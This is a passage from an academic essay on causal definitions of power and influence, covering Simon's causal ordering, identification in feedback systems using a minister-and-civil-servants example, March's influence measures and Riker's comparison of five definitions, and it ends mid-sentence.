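If resources aren't power, a definition has to refer to what one person does to another. Simon proposed replacing "A has power over B" with "A's behavior causes B's behavior". He also required the relation to be asymmetric, so that A's power over B doesn't by itself give B power over A.

The case for asymmetry is partly about ordinary language. People who say that a general has power over a private mean more than that their actions are related. That relation is symmetric, so if power were nothing more, the private would have as much power over the general as the general has over the private. Causal ordering is one-way by definition, because if we must know the general's command before we can solve for the private's action, we can't also need the action to solve for the command.

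On a day when the van comes, the shop has this structure:

$$\text{Delivery} = 1$$

$$\text{Order} := f(\text{Delivery})$$

$$\text{Act} := g(\text{Order})$$

We solve for the delivery, then the manager's order, then the employee's act. If she changed her order from "van" to "counter", he would serve customers, but if he went to the counter on his own initiative, her order would still be "van". So her behavior causes his and not the reverse, at least within the zone of acceptance and on the day in question.

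The delivery also causes his behavior, since it causes the order. But nobody would say that the delivery has power over him, which suggests that power is a kind of causation in which both cause and effect are things that people do. Simon's wording includes this restriction, because it refers to the behavior of A and of B, but like Dahl's later measure, it leaves out intention.

People in the middle of a chain raise a more difficult question. Suppose head office decides every morning whether the employee will serve or unload, and the manager only passes the decision on. In a model of the shop, her order is exogenous and she appears to be in charge. In a model of the whole company, her order is endogenous and head office comes before her. She is a cause of the employee's behavior in both models, so on Simon's definition she has power over him in both. That may be reasonable, since she could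 in principle pass on a different order. But someone asked who runs the shop would probably say "head office". To get that answer from the model, one has to ask what would happen if head office changed its decision, as well as what would happen if she changed her order.

Simon recognized exceptions to the one-way picture. These include anticipated reactions, as when a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. Mutual influence is a more common problem. Most people who spend much time together affect each other, and if they do so in the same matter and over the same period, their behavior belongs in one subset of equations with no causal order within it. Dividing time into shorter steps sometimes recovers an order, because each step can be asymmetric even when the relationship as a whole isn't. For example, a worker's complaint on Monday affects his manager's instructions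 on Tuesday, which affect his mood on Wednesday.

### What the definition gains and assumes

The definition makes claims about power easier to test. It replaces a vague claim, such as "the newspaper owner has power over the mayor," with one that could be false, such as "if the owner had opposed the new road, the mayor would have dropped it." A researcher could look for evidence by comparing roads that the owner opposed with similar ones he ignored. Simon's version also shows how political scientists could borrow methods, as Nagel later recommended. They can write equations for voters or officials in the same way that economists write them for farmers and buyers. Nagel's hope of avoiding tautologies also seems reasonable, provided researchers measure A's and B's behavior separately.

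Simon's method requires a great deal of knowledge. Hoover (2011), in *Causal Structure and Hierarchies of Model*, favors an account of causation based on Simon's but points out that it defines causes by reference to complete systems, while people have to learn about causes from incomplete systems and piecemeal evidence. Evidence in politics is often piecemeal. A historian may know from one letter that a minister changed his mind after a dinner with a banker. The letter is some evidence that the banker influenced him, but to put the two men into a causal ordering, the historian would need an equation for everything else in the model that affected the decision, including whatever made the banker raise the subject.

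The equations also have to hold when somebody acts on them. Suppose an employee has stayed late every time his manager asked, perhaps twice a year for ten years. An equation fitted to those years would imply that she completely controls whether he stays late. It could fail if she relied on it and started asking every Friday, because he might look for another job. *Herbert Simon's Causality* connects this problem with the economist Robert Lucas, whose criticism of using econometric models to evaluate policies built on Simon's distinction between relationships that survive a change of policy and those that don't.

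Druzdzel and Simon consider the objection that the procedure is itself circular, because the modeler must know what causes what before writing the equations. They reply that a typical equation has no direction on its own. It gets one only when the modeler combines it with other equations, much as the role of a truss in a bridge depends on the rest of the bridge. LeRoy guesses that economists have been reluctant to use causal diagrams because they derive their models from assumptions about preferences, endowments and markets, which contain no arrows, and so they are uncomfortable about where the arrows come from. On Simon's account, the arrows come from the pattern of variables in the equations.

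I find no fault with this reply as far as single equations go, but it is weaker for the set as a whole.

Someone still has to decide which variables are set outside the model, and disputes about power are often entirely about that decision. If we say that Ann's leaving time is set outside the model and Ben's isn't, we have nearly said that she decides when he goes home.

A minister's supporters, who think he runs his department, might write a model in which his aims are exogenous and the civil servants draft advice to serve those aims. His critics, who think the civil servants run him, might write one in which the advice is exogenous and he signs whatever they recommend. Both sets of equations can be self-contained and fit a record in which the advice and the decision always agree, so Simon's procedure would give each side the ordering it already believed in.

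The two models make different predictions about interventions. If a new minister arrives with different aims and the advice changes to suit him, that supports the model in which the minister influences the civil servants. If the senior civil servants retire and the same minister signs whatever different advice their successors give, that supports the model in which the civil servants influence him. Both could easily happen in the same department, in which case the minister and the civil servants belong in one subset of equations and the procedure gives no order between them.

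## When influence runs both ways: the identification problem, 1953 to 2026

The minister and his civil servants may influence each other over the same decision. Suppose they review several hundred spending programs a year. For each program, *a* is the budget the minister wants and *b* is the budget the civil servants recommend, both in millions of dollars above or below the usual amount. Two structural equations describe the influence:

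$$b := \beta a + u$$

$$a := \alpha b + v$$

The civil servants recommend β million more for each extra million the minister wants, and he wants α million more for each extra million they recommend. The *disturbances* *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects each side. A critical audit would change *u*, the civil servants' own view of a program, and a promise to the minister's party would change *v*, his own view. We assume for now that *u* and *v* are independent.

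Both equations contain both variables, so Simon's procedure puts *a* and *b* in one subset with no order between them. We can still solve the equations together:

$$a = \frac{v + \alpha u}{1 - \alpha\beta} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{u + \beta v}{1 - \alpha\beta}$$

Let β be 0.5 and α be 0.4. If a promise to his party adds 1 to *v*, the civil servants raise their figure by 0.5. He raises his by another 0.2 in response, they add another 0.1, and so on. His figure ends up 1.25 million higher and theirs 0.625 million higher.

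### Three measurements and four unknowns

A researcher who has only the figures in the department's files can measure how much *a* varies, how much *b* varies and how far they vary together. If $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of the disturbances, then

$$\text{Var}(a) = \frac{\sigma_v^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_u^2}{(1-\alpha\beta)^2} \qquad \text{Var}(b) = \frac{\sigma_u^2 + \beta^2\sigma_v^2}{(1-\alpha\beta)^2} \qquad \text{Cov}(a,b) = \frac{\alpha\sigma_u^2 + \beta\sigma_v^2}{(1-\alpha\beta)^2}$$

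With both disturbance variances equal to 1, these come to 1.8125, 1.953 and 1.406. The researcher wants to work backward from them to β and α, but she doesn't know the disturbance variances either, so she has three equations and four unknowns.

She might try regressing *b* on *a*, fitting the straight line that best predicts the recommendation from what the minister wants. The slope is 1.406 ÷ 1.8125 = 0.776, although β is 0.5. Ni (2026) explains the error with these two equations in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. When an audit leads the civil servants to recommend more, the minister also wants more, so *a* is correlated with *u*. Her estimate of his influence therefore includes increases that began with them. The covariance of *a* and *u* is α ÷ (1 − αβ) = 0.5, so the slope exceeds β by 0.5 ÷ 1.8125 = 0.276.

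Several quite different departments would produce the same files:

| | Effect of the minister on the civil servants (β) | Effect of the civil servants on the minister (α) | Variance of *u* | Variance of *v* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actual department | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the minister has influence | 0.776 | 0 | 0.862 | 1.8125 |
| Only the civil servants have influence | 0 | 0.72 | 1.953 | 0.8 |
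| The civil servants move against him | −0.643 | 0.9 | 4.510 | 0.863 |

Apart from rounding, every row gives the same variances, 1.8125 and 1.953, and the same covariance, 1.406. So the files don't show who influences whom, or even whether the minister pushes the recommendations up or down.

More data of the same kind would not help. If the disturbances are normally distributed, the averages, variances and covariance describe the whole distribution of *a* and *b*, so every pattern a researcher could look for is the same in all four departments. *Identification* is the question of whether a researcher could work out a causal quantity from unlimited data of a given kind. By Ni's definition, a quantity is identified within a class of models if all the models that produce the same data give it the same value. Here β is 0.5, 0.776, 0 and −0.643 in the four departments, so it isn't identified.

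Fennell (2005), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics*, reports Hoover's view that Simon treated causal order and identification as equivalent, and that this encouraged econometricians to discuss identification and stop talking about causes. Fennell still finds a connection between the two. If we interpret the equations as mechanisms, identification requires that enough causal links be absent for an experiment to be possible, at least in principle. In the department, such an experiment could use something that affects the minister but has no direct effect on the civil servants.

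### Ways to separate the two effects

Suppose that half the variance of *v* comes from opinion polls in the minister's constituency, which he reads and the civil servants ignore. Call this part of his disturbance *z*. Taking the covariance of each side of the civil servants' equation with *z* gives

$$\text{Cov}(b,z) = \beta\,\text{Cov}(a,z) + \text{Cov}(u,z)$$

If the polls are unrelated to the civil servants' own views, the last term is zero, and

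$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(b,z)}{\text{Cov}(a,z)} = \frac{0.3125}{0.625} = 0.5$$

Econometricians call a variable like *z* an *instrument*. It works because any change in the recommendations that tracks the polls must have come through the minister. Once we know β, we can work out from the three original measurements that α is 0.4.

This method of finding α assumes that *u* and *v* are independent. If a newspaper campaign can change both sides' views of a program, the covariance of *u* and *v* is a fifth unknown, and the researcher needs another instrument that affects only the civil servants. Ni describes a recent result of this kind for larger systems with feedback and hidden common causes. The result requires a known instrument for every variable.

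The assumption that the civil servants ignore the polls is also essential. If each point in the polls directly added 0.2 to their recommendation, the ratio would come to 0.65, and a researcher could not detect the mistake from the files. She has to defend the assumption using what she knows about the department.

Even so, an instrument can be far more accurate than a regression. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, simulated a loop in which one variable raises a second, which in turn lowers the first. The true effect of the first on the second was +1. Regression gave −0.125, with the wrong sign, while using an injected outside signal as an instrument gave 0.990. Politics could easily contain loops like this. If protests win concessions and concessions calm protesters, a researcher might find fewer concessions where there was more protest and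 conclude that protest doesn't work.

A change in circumstances can sometimes replace an instrument. Suppose the minister starts making more promises during an election campaign, which doubles the variance of *v* and changes nothing else. The variance of *a* rises from 1.8125 to 3.375 and the covariance from 1.406 to 2.1875. The increase in the covariance divided by the increase in the variance is 0.78125 ÷ 1.5625 = 0.5, which is β again. Ni explains a general version of this method, in which comparing periods cancels out any hidden common causes that stay the same. The method would fail if the campaign also made the civil servants more deferential, because β would have changed.

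Random assignment deals with common causes more directly, as a coin toss would have done for the manager. If a lottery decided what budget the minister asked for, an ordinary regression would give β. Few ministers would agree to this, but researchers might be able to randomize which programs' supporters meet him and use the meetings as an instrument. Both experiments assume that the civil servants treat the resulting requests like any others. If they learned that a lottery had produced a request, they would probably ignore it.

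The minister could also break the loop without randomizing anything, by writing down his figure for each program before seeing any recommendation, so that *a* := *v*. The variance of *a* would then be 1, the covariance 0.5, and the regression slope β. This still requires *u* and *v* to be independent, because a newspaper campaign would affect a figure written in advance too. It also assumes that the minister's habits don't change in other ways. A minister who knew he would get no advice might commission his own research.

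The shape of the disturbances can also help if they aren't normally distributed, for example if most are small but a few are huge. According to Ni, independent disturbances like these can narrow the possibilities to a short list of models. For the department, the list would contain the correct model and another found by solving each equation for the other variable, so that β is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 and α is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. In the other model, each round of responses is five times as large as the last, so the researcher can rule it out if she knows that the minister and the civil servants reach stable figures. Disturbances that are close to normal give very little information in a sample of realistic size.

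### Taking turns or settling together

A minister can't respond to a recommendation before he hears of it. If we record the figures every week, and each side responds to what the other said the week before, the loop becomes a chain:

$$b_t := \beta a_{t-1} + u_t \qquad\qquad a_t := \alpha b_{t-1} + v_t$$

With new, independent disturbances every week, regressing this week's recommendation on last week's request gives β.

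In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) used chains like this to explain when a single coefficient in a system of simultaneous equations has a causal meaning. They argued that such a system either approximates an underlying causal chain or describes the chain's equilibrium. Strotz's companion paper, *Interdependence As a Specification Error* (1960), treated the approximation as a mistake in the model and studied how ignoring a lag because it is short affects the estimates. Wold later wrote, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that each coefficient in a causal chain can be directly interpreted as causal, unlike those in an interdependent system.

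Basmann (1963), in *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations*, disputed the claim, which he attributed to Wold and Strotz, that only triangular systems can be recursive and causal. A system is *triangular* if its equations can be ordered so that each variable depends only on earlier ones. Basmann constructed a non-triangular model with correlated disturbances as a counterexample.

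In the department example, the timing can matter a great deal. In the original model, the disturbances for each program stay fixed while the two sides settle, and the correlation between *a* and *b* is 0.75. In the weekly model, with the same β and α but new disturbances each week, the same-week correlation is exactly zero. A researcher who looked only at same-week figures would conclude that neither side had any influence. But if an audit affects the civil servants' views for months, the lagged regression is misleading too, because last week's request already includes the minister's response to the audit. In the extreme case where the disturbances never change, the regression's slope is 0.776 once the figures have settled.

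Wold and Strotz seem right about how people influence each other, since messages take time. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* similarly attributes apparently instantaneous cycles in physical systems to leaving time out of the model. But archives rarely contain a dated record of every conversation. If the department keeps one figure per program, dozens of exchanges may have produced it, and the researcher can't recover them just by assuming that they happened in order.

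For such cases the equilibrium reading is more useful. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, work it out for systems that change continuously. A variable in their models can stand for the value at which something eventually settles, and a causal claim can describe how fixing one variable changes where the others settle. Different processes can lead to the same equilibrium equations, so we can't use the equations to work out how fast the civil servants respond or who speaks first, but we can still use them to work out what the civil servants would end up recommending if the minister's figure were fixed.

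This works only if the loop settles. The two equations have a unique solution whenever αβ isn't 1, but if the parties take turns, they reach it from any starting point only when αβ is between −1 and 1. Suppose two rival states set their arms spending by the same pair of equations, with β = 1 and α = 2, and one of them adds 1 billion dollars for reasons of its own. In the unique solution, both spend 1 billion less than before. But if they take turns, they move away from that solution: the other state adds 1 billion, the first raises its increase to 3 billion, the other matches it, and the first goes to 7 billion.

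Desai and colleagues make this distinction for engineered systems and point out that averages can hide the problem. If a loop oscillates steadily around its equilibrium, its long-run average may match the equilibrium model even though the system is almost never at equilibrium. A researcher who has only yearly averages for a government that swings between two policies could likewise mistake it for one in equilibrium.

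### Solving again after an intervention

If the prime minister orders the minister to ask for 10 million extra, *a* := 10 replaces the minister's equation, and solving again gives *b* = 5 + *u*. Because the order cuts the link from the civil servants' recommendation back to the minister's request, each million he asks for adds β to the recommendation, just as it would if he ignored them. The feedback changes the correlations in the files but leaves this causal effect at 0.5.

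There is more than one way to make the minister's figure 10, however. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows why this matters with a bathtub, an example that goes back to Iwasaki and Simon. Water runs in at a constant rate and out through the drain, and the depth settles where the two rates are equal. The deeper the water, the higher the pressure at the drain, and the higher the pressure, the faster the water leaves. In convenient units, let the inflow be 2 and the drain area and gravity be 1. The outflow is then 2, and the pressure and depth are both 4. Mooij describes three ways of setting the depth, which have different effects if we set it to 1:

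| How someone sets the depth | Outflow | Pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the tub down to that height and let it overflow | 1 | 1 |
| Disable the drain and send the inflow straight to the outflow at that height | 2 | 1 |
| Seal the tub at that height and keep it completely full | 2 | 4 |

The question "What happens if the depth is 1?" therefore has no single answer. An ordinary structural model avoids this ambiguity because each variable has its own equation, which an intervention on that variable replaces. Mooij's models have separate nodes for variables and equations, and an intervention is defined by both the variable it sets and the equation it replaces.

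The same thing can happen in the department. Suppose a lobbyist controls the civil servants and has them recommend whatever will get the minister to ask for 10 million. This replaces the civil servants' equation but leaves the minister's unchanged. With no disturbances, they have to recommend 25 million, since 0.4 × 25 = 10. When the prime minister gave the order, they recommended 5 million. The minister asks for 10 million in both cases, but his request causes the recommendation when the prime minister gives the order, whereas the recommendation causes his request when the lobbyist controls the civil servants.

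Mooij's method extends Simon's causal ordering, which remains useful when there are loops. In *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) proved that the ordering correctly represents the effects of changing an equation, as long as each subset has a unique solution before and after the change. Variables that don't come after the changed equation in the ordering stay the same. For example, if the press office announces a figure based on *a*, changing how the press office works affects neither *a* nor *b*. Changing how the civil servants work can affect *a*, *b* and the announced figure.

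It is harder to infer power from the ordering when a controller keeps adjusting until it hits its target exactly, as many thermostats do. Desai and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, such a controller comes last in the equilibrium ordering. The target determines the room's temperature, the temperature and the weather determine how much heat the room needs, and the heat determines the controller's internal state.

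A minister could behave in the same way. Suppose he wants the civil servants to recommend no increase for any program, and he applies as much pressure as that takes. The recommendations are then always zero, and his pressure varies with how much the civil servants would have liked to spend. The files would show no correlation between pressure and recommendations, and his pressure would come after the recommendations in the ordering. But he controls the recommendations completely, because a different target would produce different ones. Whether "A's behavior causes B's behavior" is true here depends on whether his behavior means the target he chose or the pressure he applied, and Simon's definition doesn't specify which.

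### When both have power

Even if the researcher solved all these problems and knew that β was 0.5 and α was 0.4, she could still wonder whether the minister has power over the civil servants.

Simon's definition seems to give two answers when *a* and *b* influence each other. Neither variable comes first in the causal ordering, so neither side's behavior causes the other's. But if we intervene to fix either variable by replacing its own equation, the other changes, so each side's behavior causes the other's. The second answer is better because two strangers with no influence on each other also have no order between them, and a definition of power should distinguish them from the minister and his civil servants.

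Simon wanted A's power over B not to imply B's power over A, and that is still true, since β could be 0.5 whatever α was. But we lose the idea that if one party has power over another in some matter, the other has none in return. That idea fits a general and a private better than it fits most people who work together.

Each side's influence also changes the size of the other's effect. When the minister's own view rises by a million, the recommendation ends up 0.625 million higher. If he ignored the civil servants, it would rise by only 0.5 million. Listening to them increases the effect of his own initiatives, because they push him further in the direction he was already going.

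People who ask who *really* runs a department may be asking about net influence. The simplest measure is β − α, which is 0.1 in the minister's favor. This works only because the minister's figure and the civil servants' figure are both in millions of dollars. If *b* were the number of staff the civil servants recommended, β would be in staff per million dollars and α in millions of dollars per member of staff, so subtracting one from the other would make no sense.

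One way around this is to measure how much of the variation on each side starts with the other. In the department, 20 percent of the variance of the recommendations comes from the minister's own views, and 14 percent of the variance of his requests comes from the civil servants' own views. These percentages have no units, but they depend on how much each side's own views vary. If the variance of the civil servants' views rose from 1 to 4, the figures would become 6 and 39 percent. The balance would shift heavily toward the civil servants, although neither side responded to the other any differently.

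A single net figure also leaves out the total amount of influence. A couple who decide everything together and two people who have never met could both have a net influence of zero. Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* avoids this by starting from a reciprocal relation between two parties and treating balance as one of its properties. In the terms used here, that would mean reporting both β and α, then comparing them if there is a reason to.

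It often makes more sense to divide influence by scope. Dahl, for example, thought one could rank senators separately by their power over foreign policy and over tax policy. A minister might decide how much to spend on schools while the civil servants decide how to build them. If his view of construction methods has no effect on them, and their view of the budget has no effect on him, there are two one-way relations, and Simon's causal ordering applies to each. A single pair of coefficients for the whole department would mix the two and make the influence look mutual.

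Specifying the scope of influence doesn't separate the two directions when both sides care about the same number, as in a negotiation over pay. It can also be misleading when people trade one matter for another. Suppose the minister accepts the civil servants' figure for defense because they have accepted his for schools. A study of defense alone would suggest that the civil servants were in charge, and a study of schools alone would suggest that the minister was. But if he had held out over defense, they would have held out over schools.

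## March's definitions and measurements of influence, 1953 to 1957

James March approached influence as a problem of measurement. Between 1953 and 1957 he studied husbands and wives, wrote a general theory of influence, published a paper on measuring it in experimental groups, and proposed a formal way to compare two people's influence. He built on Simon's papers about causation and political power, and Simon criticized a draft of his model. Dahl acknowledged a "particularly heavy debt to March" for his own 1957 approach.

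### A predictable course

March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, based his theory of influence on decisions. He thought that theories of shopping, price setting, lawmaking, propaganda and foreign affairs had a good deal in common, because all of them could describe how people or groups choose. In his theory a person is a decision-maker on a predictable course, and influence is whatever shifts that course. Influence may explain why a man who has voted for the same party six times switches after a long talk with his sister, but there would be nothing for it to explain if he voted for that party again.

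This sounds like Newton's account of motion, in which a body keeps moving in a straight line until a force acts on it. March denied that his theory committed anyone to a Newtonian psychology, and he didn't expect analogies to help much.

March's example is a President who makes an announcement and a Congressman who may act differently because of it. Suppose a researcher knows the Congressman's party, district and past votes, and estimates a 30 percent chance that he will vote for a farm bill. The President then comes out in favor of the bill, which raises the chance by 50 percentage points, to 80 percent. Dahl's measure would need a record of what the Congressman did with and without such announcements, whereas March's idea can apply to a single vote if someone can predict it.

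March set aside the possibility that the Congressman had done something earlier that led the President to make the announcement. Perhaps he spent a month persuading the White House to back the bill. If so, the 30 percent figure was wrong for him, and some of the influence ran from him to the President. A researcher who started watching on the day of the announcement would mistake the direction of that influence.

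March also warned about spurious correlation. Similar behavior by the premiers of Hungary and Romania isn't enough to show that either influences the other. In 1955 both governments were allied with the Soviet Union, so if both premiers denounced a treaty in the same week, they may both have been following Moscow. The manager's deadlines similarly created a spurious correlation between her requests and her employee's late evenings.

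Influence can also be circular within a single voter. March cited hypotheses, common in voting research, that how people intend to vote affects how much they hear of a party's position on the economy, that what they hear affects how well they think the economy is doing, and that this judgment affects how they intend to vote. He called this a closed loop, a term from control engineering. If a survey found that government supporters were more positive about the economy, researchers couldn't tell from it which part of the loop was responsible.

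### Husbands and wives

The simplest case to measure has only two people in it. March (1953), in *Husband-Wife Interaction Over Political Issues*, took married couples as his subject. In 1955 he described a method for pairs like these, which the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck had used with husbands and wives. It is called the *revealed-differences method*:

1. Give both people the same problems, each with two possible answers.
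2. Find the problems on which their answers differ.
3. Ask the pair to agree on one joint answer to each of those.
4. Work out the share of these decisions won by whichever person won more.

Suppose a husband and wife each answer twenty questions and disagree on ten. If their joint answer matches the wife's original answer on seven of those ten and the husband's on three, the index is 0.7. An index of 0.5 would mean they split the decisions evenly.

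The method is attractive because it uses each person's separate answer as the prediction of what he or she would have said alone. But March accepted the index only to the extent that one can treat the decisions as equally important. If the wife's seven wins were about parking rules and the husband's three were about war, taxes and whom to vote for, 0.7 in her favor would be a misleading measure of their relative influence.

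The index also leaves out the ten questions on which they agreed from the start. After twenty years together, they may agree on those because one of them persuaded the other years ago. If a husband had completely converted his wife, the method would reveal no differences between them, just as it would reveal none between two strangers who happened to think alike.

March doubted that a single number for influence would often be useful. He considered listing the decisions each person makes alone. Some lists can be compared without weighting the decisions by importance. If a husband alone chose the car in 1945, and in 1955 he alone chooses the car and manages the savings, his influence has grown, because the second list contains everything in the first and more. But if he chooses the car and his wife manages the savings, neither list contains the other, and we need to know how much choosing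 the car matters compared with managing the savings. No decision can be on both spouses' lists at the same time, so this method can rank them at a given date only if one of them decides nothing alone.

Influence can be divided in other ways than by subject matter. March suggested that it may also be necessary to separate influence over which alternatives people consider from influence over which one they pick. For example, a wife who lists three candidates she likes may not mind which of them her husband chooses. The method of revealed differences would not detect her influence over the list, because the researcher supplies the alternatives. March also suggested separating influence over particular acts from influence over the values behind them.

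Other methods may not agree with the revealed-differences index because they measure different things. An observer can record a conversation as it happens and try to see who is influencing whom. A researcher can ask people who has influence, as Floyd Hunter did in his 1953 book on community power. In the couple above, the husband might do two thirds of the talking, and both might name him as the one who decides about politics, while the wife still wins seven differences out of ten. All three results could be accurate if she lets him talk and he gets his way on the few questions that both of them care about most.

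Even close agreement between the measures would be weaker evidence than it looks. People may name whoever talks most as the most influential because they assume that talking brings influence, and two of the measures would then match even if the talker changed nobody's mind.

Laboratory experiments give a researcher more control over subjects' starting points. In one kind, the experimenter forbids people to communicate and gives them problems foreign to their experience. March thought the results were hard to interpret, though he valued them as evidence of how a follower copes with uncertainty. Because the subjects have hardly any prior view of these problems, even a small influence should show up clearly. But the same influence might not change a long-held opinion on a familiar subject such as taxes.

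### The outcome matrix

In *Measurement Concepts in the Theory of Influence* (1957), March compared influence differently. As Riker presents the definition in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), two roles choose from the same list of behaviors, and each pair of choices leads to an outcome in a matrix. The role whose choice narrows the possible outcomes more has more influence.

In symbols, let $Q_{hk}$ be the set of outcomes that are still possible once role $h$ has chosen behavior $k$, and let $m$ be some measure of the size of a set. Then role 1 has at least as much influence as role 2 when

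$$m(Q_{1k}) \le m(Q_{2k})$$

The smaller set goes with the greater influence, because a role that leaves little open has settled a lot.

Suppose a mayor and a town council can each support or oppose a new park. The numbers are the acres of park the town gets.

| | Council supports | Council opposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayor supports | 10 | 8 |
| Mayor opposes | 2 | 0 |

Before anyone chooses, the park could be anything from 0 to 10 acres. Let *m* be the gap between the largest and smallest outcomes in a set. If the mayor supports the park, the town gets 8 or 10 acres, so *m* is 2. If the council supports it, the town gets 2 or 10 acres, so *m* is 8. *m* is also 2 when the mayor opposes the park and 8 when the council does. The mayor has more influence than the council because the mayor's choice leaves a smaller gap in both cases.

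With two behaviors and this choice of *m*, the definition compares causal effects. The gap of 2 acres that remains after the mayor chooses is the difference that the council's choice makes, and the gap of 8 acres that remains after the council chooses is the difference that the mayor's choice makes. So in this example "the mayor has more influence" means that her choice changes the size of the park by more than the council's does. A researcher who already knew both effects would learn nothing new from the ranking.

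The ranking changes with the choice of *m*. If *m* is the number of different outcomes in a set, each choice by either side leaves two acreages possible, so the mayor and council have equal influence. The ranking also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. In the next table, *m* is still the number of different outcomes, and the two acres that the council's support adds contain the park's only playground.

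| What we record | Outcomes left when the mayor supports / opposes | Outcomes left when the council supports / opposes | More influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact acreage | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | Equal |
| At least 5 acres, or less | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | Mayor |
| All 10 acres, or less | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | Equal |
| Some park, or none | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | Equal |
| A playground, or none | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Council |

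The town is the same in every row. One could set aside the last row on the grounds that the playground is a separate matter from the size of the park, and that any sensible account of influence has to specify its scope. But the second and third rows are both about size and differ only in where we draw the line. At 5 acres the mayor decides alone, and at 10 acres each side has a veto.

The requirement that both roles choose from the same behaviors is also awkward, because a manager gives orders and an employee carries them out. We can get round this by letting each of them *want* one of two jobs. Suppose the jobs are the counter and the van. Both are inside the employee's zone of acceptance, so he does whichever the manager wants. Her choice leaves one possible outcome and his leaves two, so she has more influence. Now replace the van with the double shift, which he refuses to work unless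 he wants it himself, and suppose she won't pay for one that she doesn't want. He then works it only if they both want it. For either of them, wanting the counter leaves one possible outcome and wanting the double shift leaves two, so they have equal influence.

This definition also differs from the 1955 one, under which the President influenced the Congressman by changing what he did. In the matrix, the mayor and the council can each decide without knowing or caring what the other thinks, and the mayor still has more influence. Her influence is over the park, and the matrix doesn't show whether she also influences the council.

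### Predicting what people would have done

The 1955 definition avoids the problem of choosing a matrix, but it depends heavily on the prediction. In the earlier example, the Congressman had a 30 percent chance of voting for the farm bill. A second researcher knows everything the first one does, and also knows that the President is about to announce his support and that this Congressman usually follows him. She predicts an 80 percent chance. When the announcement comes, the Congressman does what she expected, so by her prediction nothing has changed his course and the President has had no influence.

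Neither researcher has made a forecasting mistake, but if influence means any departure from the prediction, we will find less of it as we get better at predicting people. The most obedient employee would seem to be the least influenced, since everybody knows he'll do what the manager tells him. March thought legitimacy resembled habit, and hoped to use psychologists' work on habit to study the influence of people whom others regard as entitled to give orders. But habitual obedience is predictable, so by this definition it would seem to involve little influence.

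March excluded from his analysis any system, whether one personality or several, in which the internal variables determine all the others. If a model already accounted for the President, the Congressman and everything that affected either of them, nothing from outside could change the course of anyone's behavior.

The natural fix is to leave the influencer out of the prediction. The 30 percent figure is then the chance that the Congressman would vote for the bill if the President kept quiet, and 80 percent is the chance if the President speaks. The difference is the causal effect of the announcement, measured against the President's silence. This seems to be what March needed, and it makes influence in his sense very hard to distinguish from an ordinary causal effect.

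It also means that the baseline describes something that may never have happened. This is manageable for one announcement, because Presidents keep quiet about plenty of bills, and a researcher can look at how similar Congressmen voted on those. It is harder to measure how far a husband has influenced his wife's politics over twenty years, because we would need to know how she would vote if she had never met him. We could start with the votes of unmarried women of her age in the same town, but a woman who marries a committed Republican was probably different from them before the wedding.

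## Riker's comparison of five definitions of power, 1964

In March's examples, a mayor influences the size of a park and a President influences a Congressman, and it isn't obvious that these are the same thing. By 1964 there were several more formal definitions of power, and Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, compared five of them. He admired all five and admitted that he had tried to produce something similar and failed. But he thought scholars were still "not at all sure of what we are talking about" when they used the word. He concluded that they disagreed about power because they disagreed about causes.

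### The five definitions

The five include the familiar definitions by March and Dahl. March defines the role with more influence as the one whose choice leaves fewer outcomes open. Dahl defines A's power over B as the amount by which A's act raises the probability of B's act.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a third in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. It applies to bodies in which votes alone decide what happens. Imagine the members joining the supporters of a bill one at a time. The member whose vote turns a losing group into a winning one is *pivotal*. A member's power is the share of all possible joining orders in which he is pivotal:

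$$P_i = \frac{m(i)}{n!}$$

Here *m(i)* is the number of orders in which member *i* is pivotal, and *n*! is the total number of orders, which is 6 for three members and 24 for four. Each order has exactly one pivotal member, so the members' shares add up to 1.

Dorwin Cartwright, a social psychologist, thought an act by A creates two forces in B, one to comply and one to resist. The strength of the act is the first force minus the second, and A's power over B is the strength of A's strongest available act. Suppose a manager's polite request gives an employee a push of 5 toward staying late and 2 against it, while a threat gives him 9 and 8. The strengths are 3 and 1, so the manager's power is 3. Riker thought this would be exactly Dahl's formula if one could translate the forces into probabilities. I doubt that, because Dahl compares what B does with and without the act, whereas Cartwright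 compares two effects of the same act.

Georg Karlsson, a sociologist, measured A's power over B by how much A can change B's reward. It is the difference between the best and worst results A can give B when B does whatever is best for himself. If the manager's choice of shifts can leave the employee with anything from 2 to 10 units of satisfaction, her power over him is 10 − 2 = 8. If he can change her satisfaction by 3 units, her relative power is 8 − 3 = 5. This subtraction assumes that his satisfaction and hers are measured in the same units, much as β − α did for the minister and his civil servants.

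### Pairs and groups, outcomes and people

Riker found that none of these definitions follows from another, and he counted at least four distinct meanings among the five. He also doubted that a more general definition could combine them, because some conflict. For example, a committee member who can ruin any colleague's career has a lot of power by Karlsson's definition, but if the others unite against him for that reason, he may lose every vote.

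One difference is the number of people involved. Cartwright's definition is about a pair. Dahl and Karlsson also measure pairs, and they deal with larger groups by comparing every pair. Shapley and Shubik start with the whole group, and their index is trivial for two voters because either one outvotes the other and has all the power, or they have to agree and each has half. March compares two roles at a time, but Riker put him closer to Shapley and Shubik because March's set of outcomes belongs to the whole group. The number matters because, with a third person, two can combine against one. Riker noted that economists likewise have separate theories of prices for one seller, two sellers and a few.

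The definitions also differ in what power is over. Riker called power over outcomes "ego-oriented" and power over other people "other-oriented". To show the difference, he imagined three participants who have equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence one another:

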